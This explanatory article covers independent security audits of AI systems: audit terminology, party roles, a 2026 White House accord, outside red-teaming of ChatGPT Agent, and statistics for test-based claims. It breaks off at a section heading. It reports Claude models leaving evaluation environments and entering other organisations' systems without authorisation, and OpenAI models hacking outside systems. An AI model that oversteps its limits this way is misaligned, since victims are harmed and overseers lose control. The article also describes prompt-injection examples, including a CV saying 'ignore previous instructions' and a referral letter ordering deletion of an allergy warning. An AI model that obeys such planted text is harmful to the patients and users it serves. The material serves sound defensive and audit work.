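# Independent security audits of AI systems and how to report audit status to users and regulators

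## What a security audit of an AI system is and who takes part

An independent security audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that runs it, by people who did not build it and do not depend on the result. The auditors collect evidence and compare it with criteria such as a technical standard, a law, or the company's written claims. They record each weakness or departure from the criteria as a finding, and end with a written conclusion that outsiders can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, food supply chains or consumer products.

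AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems and vouching for the results, is a young industry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted over 524 companies in the country's market in 2024. California and dozens of countries are seeking mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits. Government institutes in the UK and the US have also tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies pick. The government tests make that a slight overstatement, but it is a sensible starting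 assumption for a buyer reading a vendor's security page.

An AI system includes more than its model, which consists of weights (the numbers learned in training) and an architecture that determines how the computer uses them. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, also counts the standing instructions that precede a user's text, the programs that pass one model's output to another, and any database from which the system retrieves documents. These additions change what the system can do. For example, a model with no skill at hacking may gain some once its instructions include the manual for a piece of attack software. A company that rewrites those instructions may therefore need a new audit, even though the model is the same.

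### Three meanings of "AI security"

A "security audit" of an AI system can mean checking how well the model and its machines are protected against theft or tampering, how well an application resists hostile input, or how well safeguards stop users from using a working system to cause harm. Each involves different attackers and requires different skills, so an auditor who has checked one has usually learned little about the others.

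Theft and tampering are the risks closest to ordinary information security. The main target is the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model, but attackers may also want customer data, research secrets and computing power. Sharkey and colleagues want the owners of highly capable systems to know where every copy of the weights is. They also raise the risk that a future system might copy itself out of its owner's control, which doesn't arise when guarding ordinary valuables.

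Hostile input mostly means prompt injection, an attack in which a system follows instructions in text it should only read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Security specialists call this variant indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools to use it against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

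The comparison in David C's title explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process separates the two. Filters that look for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" help little, since an attacker can keep rewording them.

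David C thinks there may never be a complete fix and advises designers to limit the damage instead. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools connected to the model. When a model reads material from some party, its powers should therefore drop to that party's. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should be able to do no more than a stranger could.

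Misuse differs because the attacker may be a paying customer and the system may be working as built. Safeguards are technical measures or processes that prevent the system from causing harm, such as a model's trained refusal to help with a weapon or a filter on its answers. An auditor of safeguards assesses how much skill and time it takes to get around them. Brundage and colleagues class misuse under "safety" and reserve "security" for protecting the system, its infrastructure and its data. A company can therefore honestly publish a "security audit" that did not test its safeguards. Readers can check whether safeguards were included by looking at the audit's scope, which is the set of components, versions, period and kinds of attack it covers.

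### Tests, audits and certificates

Seven terms cover most of the work that companies advertise under the heading of security.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what criteria | What document results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The maker, a customer or a laboratory | A set procedure for measuring one or more characteristics | Test results |
| Evaluation | Anyone with enough access | Often no pass mark; the aim is to measure or describe | Results, often within the developer's own account of its model |
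| Red teaming | The maker's staff or invited outsiders | A list of harms or attacker goals | A record of the attacks that worked |
| Penetration test | Security testers, in-house or hired | The system's security features, within agreed limits | A list of weaknesses and how the testers exploited them |
| Audit | A qualified examiner, who for an independent audit comes from outside | A standard, law or claim, chosen before the work starts | An audit report with a conclusion |
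| Certification | An independent certification body | Published requirements | A certificate |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | International standards for certifiers | Formal recognition of the certifier |

A test produces a measurement, which can be judged a pass or a fail only against a criterion. If a filter stops 96 out of 100 attacks, whether that is good enough depends on what the filter protects.

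Red teaming and penetration testing both mean attacking a system with permission. In one of the definitions in the *penetration testing* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testers mimic real attacks and usually look for combinations of weaknesses that give them more access than any single weakness would. AI red teaming borrows these techniques but has a broader scope. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that practitioners try to cover a model's entire "harm surface", but concedes that the discipline lacks a coherent theory. A red teamer may, for example, persuade a chatbot to give dangerous advice without breaking into anything. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in treating red teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing and evaluation.

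*Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set in advance. This definition is hard to apply to AI because many of the requirements do not exist yet. Sharkey and colleagues therefore use "audit" more broadly, to include evaluations with no agreed pass mark, such as checks for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues stay closer to the ordinary sense, in which auditors verify the company's own claims and also judge its practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Without that judgement of its practices, a company that claims almost nothing would pass easily. The stricter usage also serves readers better, because they cannot tell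 what a favourable conclusion means unless the criteria are named.

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company certified to an ISO standard got its certificate from a separate certification body. Accreditation is voluntary for these bodies, and the lack of it does not prove that a certifier is disreputable. A company can also state for itself that its product meets a standard. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, calls such a statement a "declaration" and uses "certification" only when a third party is involved. Neither a declaration nor a certification is by itself a legal guarantee.

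### First, second and third parties

ISO and IEC classify all this work by the performer's relationship to what is being examined. A first party provides the thing being examined or is itself that thing. A second party has a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator that enforces consumer protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Work by a hired outsider is still first-party if the provider keeps control, as when a consultant performs an internal audit on the provider's behalf.

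Writers on AI use the same terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses "second-party" for an evaluator under contract. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, counts among its "third-party assessors" firms that only supply a developer with expertise or extra staff and do little to check claims. If a developer hires a small security firm for three weeks of red teaming and directs the work, the firm is a first party to ISO and IEC, a second party in *FLARE-AI* and a third party to the Forum. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "third-party tested". It is more useful to ask whether the outsider was free to choose its methods and to report what it found, because those freedoms make a review independent.

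*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, distinguishes four roles in an audit: the responsible party, the engaging party that commissions the work, the practitioner who carries out the independent examination, and the intended users of the report. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that commissions an audit of itself is both the responsible and the engaging party, which gives it influence over the audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

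### Who relies on the result, and why they cannot check for themselves

Clinics, banks and other customers consult audits when they choose a supplier. The people who use the product depend on the same audits, usually without reading them. Insurers need audits to price policies. Boards need them to decide whether to release a system, and regulators need them to judge whether a company complies with the law. None of these groups can examine the system themselves.

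The people who use, insure or oversee an AI system often have limited means of checking its security themselves. Users see only a text box. Business customers, even those with good engineers, normally get black-box access, so they can send the system inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect the weights or internal computations. Insurers lack standardised data on this novel risk, and some have responded by excluding AI-related harms from their policies altogether. A board can demand any document but depends on managers and staff to interpret it, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Regulators may have legal powers but not the specialists or speed to use them on a fast-changing product. In most industries, governments set the standards and punish violations but leave the auditing to others.

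An auditor reads confidential material and publishes only a conclusion, because some details would help attackers or competitors and many mean nothing without expert interpretation. Some conclusions deserve much more confidence than others, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains notoriously hard, even for experts, to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

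### An invented example: the clinic assistant

The following case is invented, though its parts are ordinary ones. A company sells clinics an AI assistant that answers staff questions, drafts letters and books appointments. It has five components:

- a hosted model, which a separate supplier trains and runs;
- a document store, which holds the clinic's letters and guidelines;
- connectors to clinic software, through which the assistant reads and changes calendars and patient records;
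- an access gateway, which checks who is asking and what that person may see;
- a logging service, which records every request and action.

An outside firm has audited the gateway and the logging service. The other three components have passed their makers' tests but are unaudited, because no independent party has examined them. The company's audit status is the full account of which components and versions were audited, by whom, when, against what criteria, and with what result.

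Suppose a stranger sends the clinic a referral letter with a hidden line telling the assistant to delete a patient's allergy warning. The letter goes into the document store, and the next morning a nurse asks for a summary of new referrals. The gateway authenticates the nurse and correctly allows the request. The model reads the letter, treats the hidden line as an instruction and calls a connector, which deletes the warning. The logging service records each step accurately. The two audited components, the gateway and the logging service, both worked correctly, but the missing warning puts the patient at risk.

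A receptionist who asks the assistant to forge a prescription is testing the model's safeguards. A thief who wants the model's weights has to attack the supplier. The supplier's systems are also the hardest for the company to open to an auditor, because the company does not hold the weights and can show only what its contract lets it see. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a business that builds on someone else's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

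## What internal testing shows and what an outside reviewer adds

The company that builds an AI system usually does most of the testing. The maker of the clinic assistant, for example, can test its access gateway every time an engineer changes the code, while an outside firm may see the gateway for a few weeks a year. An outside review is therefore worth paying for mainly because it can find flaws that the company's own people would miss or keep quiet about.

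### Strengths and weaknesses of internal teams

Internal testers can read the code, logs and design documents, and ask the engineer who wrote a component how it is supposed to work. They can test a build the day it is ready and report any flaw directly to someone who can fix it. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams know their own systems deeply, and that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. The Forum's members are developers, so this conclusion suits them, but it is hard to dispute because an outsider who arrives for three weeks will spend part of that time learning what the insiders already know.

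Insiders can also test continuously, which an annual audit cannot do, and this matters when attackers keep changing their methods. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming of the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user, so hostile text on any page could reach it. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a program for success, to search for working attacks so it can patch the flaws before criminals exploit them.

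Working closely on a design also gives engineers blind spots. The clinic assistant's engineers think of the document store as holding the clinic's own letters, so they may write hundreds of tests in which a staff member types something hostile and none in which a letter contains it. A colleague who sat through the same design meetings will probably make the same assumption, so adding internal testers may not help much.

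Internal testers also have little time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. Testers who find a problem late in that cycle have to ask their own employer to delay a launch.

The company also decides what to do with its test results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, more internal testing would have changed little, because staff had already seen the danger. They needed a way to get the warning past those executives.

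### Internal audit

Large companies in other industries have long had an internal audit function, separate from the teams that test products for flaws. It checks whether the company's tests and other controls work, and reports to the board of directors. Suppose the clinic assistant's test team says the gateway blocked every forged login. An internal auditor would ask who chose the logins, whether clinics run the version the team tested, and what happened to the failures the team recorded last spring.

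Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies and financial firms. Gomez and colleagues describe a version for frontier developers in which a chief audit executive proposes a plan and the board approves it. The auditors should then have unrestricted access to information inside the company.

Outside auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the people who make decisions about it. An audit of the model might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, slows releases and goes out of date quickly as people invent new attacks. It also doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logging, weight protection and incident response, which change more slowly. A governance audit examines who can halt a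 release and whether warnings reach that person. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the OpenAI report suggests that governance deserves attention because, by its account, decision-makers ignored the warnings.

A company can staff the audit function with employees, hire an outside firm, or mix the two. Using employees keeps secrets inside the company, but readers have more reason to doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access the job needs. More frequent audits keep the conclusions current but take more time from the development and safety teams.

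Frontier developers showed few signs of having an internal audit function when Gomez and colleagues published their paper in December 2025. The companies commissioned outside evaluations of specific model capabilities and held ordinary security certificates, but the paper found little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Even a good internal audit function would still be a first party in ISO's terms. Its reports go to the board, so a clinic choosing a supplier will probably never read one.

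### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent attempt to combine internal and external checks is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's new official term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, after a series of embarrassing disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported test incidents.

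The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some deadlines on 3 December.

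| Layer | What the company commits to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Give a team the power to ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
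| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

This structure addresses the problem of ignored warnings because both the internal checkers and the outsider report to directors, so an executive who wants to launch on time cannot easily suppress a finding. The companies also agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, which is faster than most legislation. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

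The accord commits companies to an outside assessment, but only of whether their controls work "as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A developer that expects its filter to stop only half of all attacks would therefore pass if the filter stopped half.

The deadlines make this worse, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it writes its own minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The December statement is also unclear about the auditor's role. As reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is one of the controls an auditor is supposed to check, so an auditor that does the monitoring will examine its own work.

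Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires, and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' own work.

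Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules. That is a reason for caution about the remedies, particularly accreditation, but the gap is plain from the text of the accord, which specifies only an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

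Businesses that build on the signatories' models get little from the accord directly. It contains no commitments about the clinic assistant, and if a signatory supplies the assistant's hosted model, the auditor's report goes to that signatory's board committee. The clinic company would have to ask for a copy, and the signatory could refuse.

### Three jobs for an outside assessor

"Assess the controls" can mean anything from reading a file to attacking a model for weeks. The Frontier Model Forum names three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

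Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun some of the tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. This sometimes exposes mistakes in the original run, a biased scoring method, or a result that changes when the prompt is reworded slightly. The assessor often can't repeat a test exactly, because a model can give different answers to the same question and the developer may not be able to share everything the test needs. An assessor can instead review the design of the tests, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Such a review can't catch errors that arise only when the tests run. An assessor can also examine the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release, looking for weak steps and unstated assumptions.

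In a robustness assessment, the outside reviewer chooses the methods, which may include red teaming. Of the three functions, this one is most likely to expose an assumption that everyone inside the company shares.

Supplementation adds people or expertise to the developer's own testing, so it does little to check the developer's claims. For example, a company with no biologists may hire some to design a test for dangerous biological knowledge in its AI system.

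The Forum suggests that light confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, with robustness work added as the model gets closer. This is sensible if the developer knows how far away the model is. Developers usually estimate that distance from their own tests, so an error in those tests could also lead them to order too little outside review.

### Why different methods matter: a worked example

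The value of an outside review depends heavily on whether the reviewer does something new. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of products of a certain kind have a serious flaw, that internal tests catch half of these flaws, and that no test raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 products, 300 have a flaw, and the internal tests catch 150 of them. The other 150 pass along with the 700 sound products, so a product that passes still has a 150 in 850 chance, or about 18%, of having a serious flaw.

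Now an outside reviewer examines the 850 products that passed.

| Reviewer | Flawed products that still pass | All products that pass | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the internal tests exactly | 150 | 850 | 18% |
| Catches 60% of all flaws, including every flaw that the internal tests catch | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| Uses different methods and catches 60% of the flaws that the internal tests missed | 60 | 760 | 8% |

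The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before any testing, *m* is the share of flaws that the internal tests miss, and *r* is the share of those missed flaws that the reviewer also misses, then the chance of a flaw after two clean results is *pmr* / (*pmr* + 1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.3, *m* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, so the chance is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%.

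Most of the difficulty comes from *r*. A reviewer could truthfully advertise a 60% detection rate in either of the last two rows, but one row leaves nearly twice as much risk as the other. A buyer therefore learns more by asking what the reviewer tried that the company had not than by asking for the detection rate. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the two rows, since insiders and outsiders read the same research and some flaws are hard for anyone to find.

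The first row slightly understates the value of replication, because it assumes that the company ran its tests properly. If a mistake in the test software meant the internal tests caught only 20% of flaws instead of half, a clean result would leave a 26% chance of a serious flaw, but the company would still believe the chance was 18%. A reviewer who repeated the tests might notice the mistake. Repeating the tests can therefore help check whether the 18% is justified, but it can't reduce the risk below that figure.

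### The 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, government testers found serious weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had also tested. The agent operates a computer to carry out tasks for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for ways to take control of the agent, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Both worked with OpenAI voluntarily.

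CAISI's team tested the agent in July 2025 and, with help from ChatGPT Agent, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to a summary by LLMBase, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to get past the security protections and remotely control computer systems that the agent was using. Both were traditional software vulnerabilities, and it took further analysis to show how an attacker could exploit them. CAISI combined them with agent hijacking, in which hostile content takes over an agent's behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI, which fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

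OpenAI attributes the discovery to CAISI's mix of disciplines. This is plausible, because a software specialist might dismiss a bug that sits behind an AI-based protection, and an AI specialist might not look for the bug at all. In the example of the overlapping tests, CAISI also added something because its methods differed from those already in use. The success rate and the repair time both come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing a fast response, though it also had to admit that the attack worked.

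UK AISI's work lasted longer. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that it began in May 2025 and involved weekly rounds of red teaming across ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with access to non-public tools. The testers could also see the agent's internal chains of reasoning, a level of access VentureBeat calls unprecedented. Testing in weekly rounds gave the outside testers some of the speed that an internal team normally has.

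OpenAI had also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. In all, the red teams exposed seven "universal" exploits, which work across many different requests. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to fix problems before launch, according to VentureBeat. The recruited researchers are a good example of supplementation because OpenAI ran the testing programme and they added knowledge that most software companies lack.

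The testers were looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent rather than judging it against set criteria, so their work was not an audit. A customer could conclude that OpenAI had fixed certain flaws, but not that the product had met a standard.

### Later finds, and what outsiders miss

Outsiders were still finding serious flaws in OpenAI's agents a year later. In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported one it called AgentForger. It let an attacker set up a hidden agent in a victim's account, with access to services the victim had already connected, and then send it instructions from outside. SecurityWeek dates the report to 4 June and the fix to 8 June. The clinic assistant faces a similar danger, because its connectors already have permission to change patient records.

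Outside reviewers miss things too. On 4 August 2025, shortly after CAISI's tests, the security vendor Aurascape reported another weakness in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI patched within two weeks. It affected only the temporary virtual machine behind a single user's session and exposed no customer data, but it could have let users get around safeguards. That part of the product may have been outside the scope of CAISI's tests. Either way, a customer who heard in July that government experts had examined the agent, and that OpenAI had fixed everything they found, would have been wrong to think that no weaknesses remained.

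Outside testing can also create risks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking evaluations run by outsiders. UK AISI had switched on internet access to make its tests realistic and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The testing company Irregular had intended to keep its exercises isolated from the internet. A developer that gives an outsider a capable model with weakened safeguards therefore needs to check the outsider's security before testing starts.

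## What may be claimed for a component that was tested but not audited

The clinic assistant's hosted model, document store and connectors have been tested but not audited, and the company still has to describe them to clinics. "Tested" is true but vague, and "secure" claims more than the tests have shown. Several claims fall between these two, and an honest company makes the strongest one its evidence supports.

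### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests exist | The test plan or test code | Nobody may have run them |
| The tests passed on this version | An exact version number, dated results, and the number of runs, including failures | The tests may be weak |
| Known attacks fail | A named list of attacks, with the number of tries and successes for each | New attacks, or new variants of old ones, may work |
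| No attack of a stated kind and effort succeeds | A record of skilled attackers who changed their methods as they went, with their time, tools and access | Other kinds of attack, or more effort, may work |
| The component is secure | An argument that covers every attack that matters | Nothing, if the argument is right |

Even the claim that a test passed needs care, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which each prompt was run under 20 settings on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. A single run agreed with the majority result for only 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised agreement to 95%. A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the supplier updates the hosted model in March, the company's February results are for a version that clinics no longer use.

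Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how a claim about known attacks differs from a claim of safety. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced Fable 5 on 9 June as a model that the company had "made safe for general use". A jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) then prompted US export controls. By 1 July the model was back with a new filter that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The June announcement also described the safeguards, but the July claim, though narrow, is more useful because it specifies one technique and gives a rate. If 1% of attempts still worked, and each attempt were independent, someone who repeated the attack 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

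A maker who claims that no attack of a stated kind and effort succeeds has to report who attacked and how hard they tried. Suppose two testers with the source code spend ten days trying to make the connectors change a record outside the user's permissions, and fail. Their failure is evidence of security only if they would have broken into a weak system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring the testers' success rate on a reference model known to have the weakness. If they can break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, their failure raises the odds that the system is strong ninefold. If they can also break 85% of strong systems, the odds rise by only half, although the testers could still report a 90% success rate on weak systems.

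The maker can search for new attacks itself, but a clinic then has only the maker's word that the testers were skilled, that nobody steered them away from weak spots, and that the company reported every result. Unaudited testing therefore supports only the claim that known attacks fail. Beyond that, the maker can truthfully report only that its own team searched for new attacks for a certain time and found none. That is weaker than claiming that no new attack succeeds, and no amount of testing supports the claim that the component is secure.

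### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the maker sends the connectors 300 forbidden requests, such as a change to the record of a patient whom the user may not see, and the connectors block all of them. If the connectors let through a share *p* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance that they block all *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

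Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Kaur applies the same rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and finds that even with a perfect score, the failure rate could be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

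A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if failures were accidental, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *m* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and a program can easily make a thousand tries.

| Clean trials | Failure rate the trials still allow | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
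| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep the attacker's chance below 5%, *p* must be below about 0.0000513, and 3 divided by that number is about 58,000. As a rule of thumb, the maker needs 58 clean trials for every attempt that the component has to withstand.

The 1% is the highest failure rate consistent with 300 clean trials, and the connectors' actual rate may be much lower. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a less pessimistic method to assess how much trust software in aircraft and nuclear plants deserves after a period without failure. In its model, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another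 1,000 is one half. Counting trials instead of hours, the connectors would have a 300 in 1,300 chance, or 23%, of handling 1,000 more requests like those in the tests without failure. Raising that to 95% would take 19,000 clean trials.

This is still discouraging when the requirement is strict. Civil aviation commonly demands less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, more than 100,000 years, to give even odds of a billion more. Someone who already trusts the software needs less testing, but their conclusion then depends mostly on that trust. In one of the paper's examples, testers who run a program for 1,000 hours and want to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must more or less believe that figure before they start.

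Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of clean trials starts again after each one. A maker that fixes the connectors after test 290 can't add the next ten passes and claim 300 clean trials.

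Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the message of their earlier paper still held. Cheaper computers had made very long test runs practical, but this shifted the doubt to the software that runs the tests and the rule that decides whether each one passed. In AI testing, a second model often judges the results, as in *The Instability of Safety*, and its mistakes can hide failures. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit.

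Makers can overcount their trials. If they write tests by varying a few templates, the results within each family tend to be similar, so the tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests would. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 tests in families of 25 are equivalent to about 88 independent tests. A red teamer who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different person or random seed.

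The report also has to specify what was counted. Kaur's example is the published account of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which produced a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the account doesn't give the total number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt, but not one for the individual answers that users receive.

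### Attackers who adapt

All of these figures, including the 58,000, assume that the attacker's requests resemble the tests. A real attacker looks for requests that the tests missed. Suppose only an odd combination of characters in a patient's name triggers a flaw in the connectors, and one in a million of the maker's random test requests contains that combination. A run of 58,000 tests has about a 6% chance of finding the flaw, but an attacker who works out the combination from the code or an error message can succeed on every try.

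A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 39, so engineers can test it at one load and trust it at a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. They advised choosing tests that are statistically representative of real use, which works for accidental failures, the subject of their work. When a component is under attack, real use includes whatever the attacker chooses to send, and no sample taken beforehand can represent that. Kaur's formal version of this argument is that, without an assumption linking the tests to the conditions of use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

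Tests that use only existing attacks can greatly underestimate how vulnerable an AI agent is. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The agent read emails, files and websites containing hidden instructions. The strongest existing attack took control of it 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used for practice. A maker who had run only the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate sevenfold. Current models are better defended, but tests of them have the same limitation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. The new attacks broke most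 of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Newer models have the same problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models and found at least one working attack on every model. The number of attacks that worked differed sharply between models, so the results are still useful to a buyer choosing between them.

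Repeated attempts also don't follow the simple formula closely. CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The five tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the average described none of them well. A result for one use of a model can also fail to hold for another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

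### What one unaudited component does to the whole

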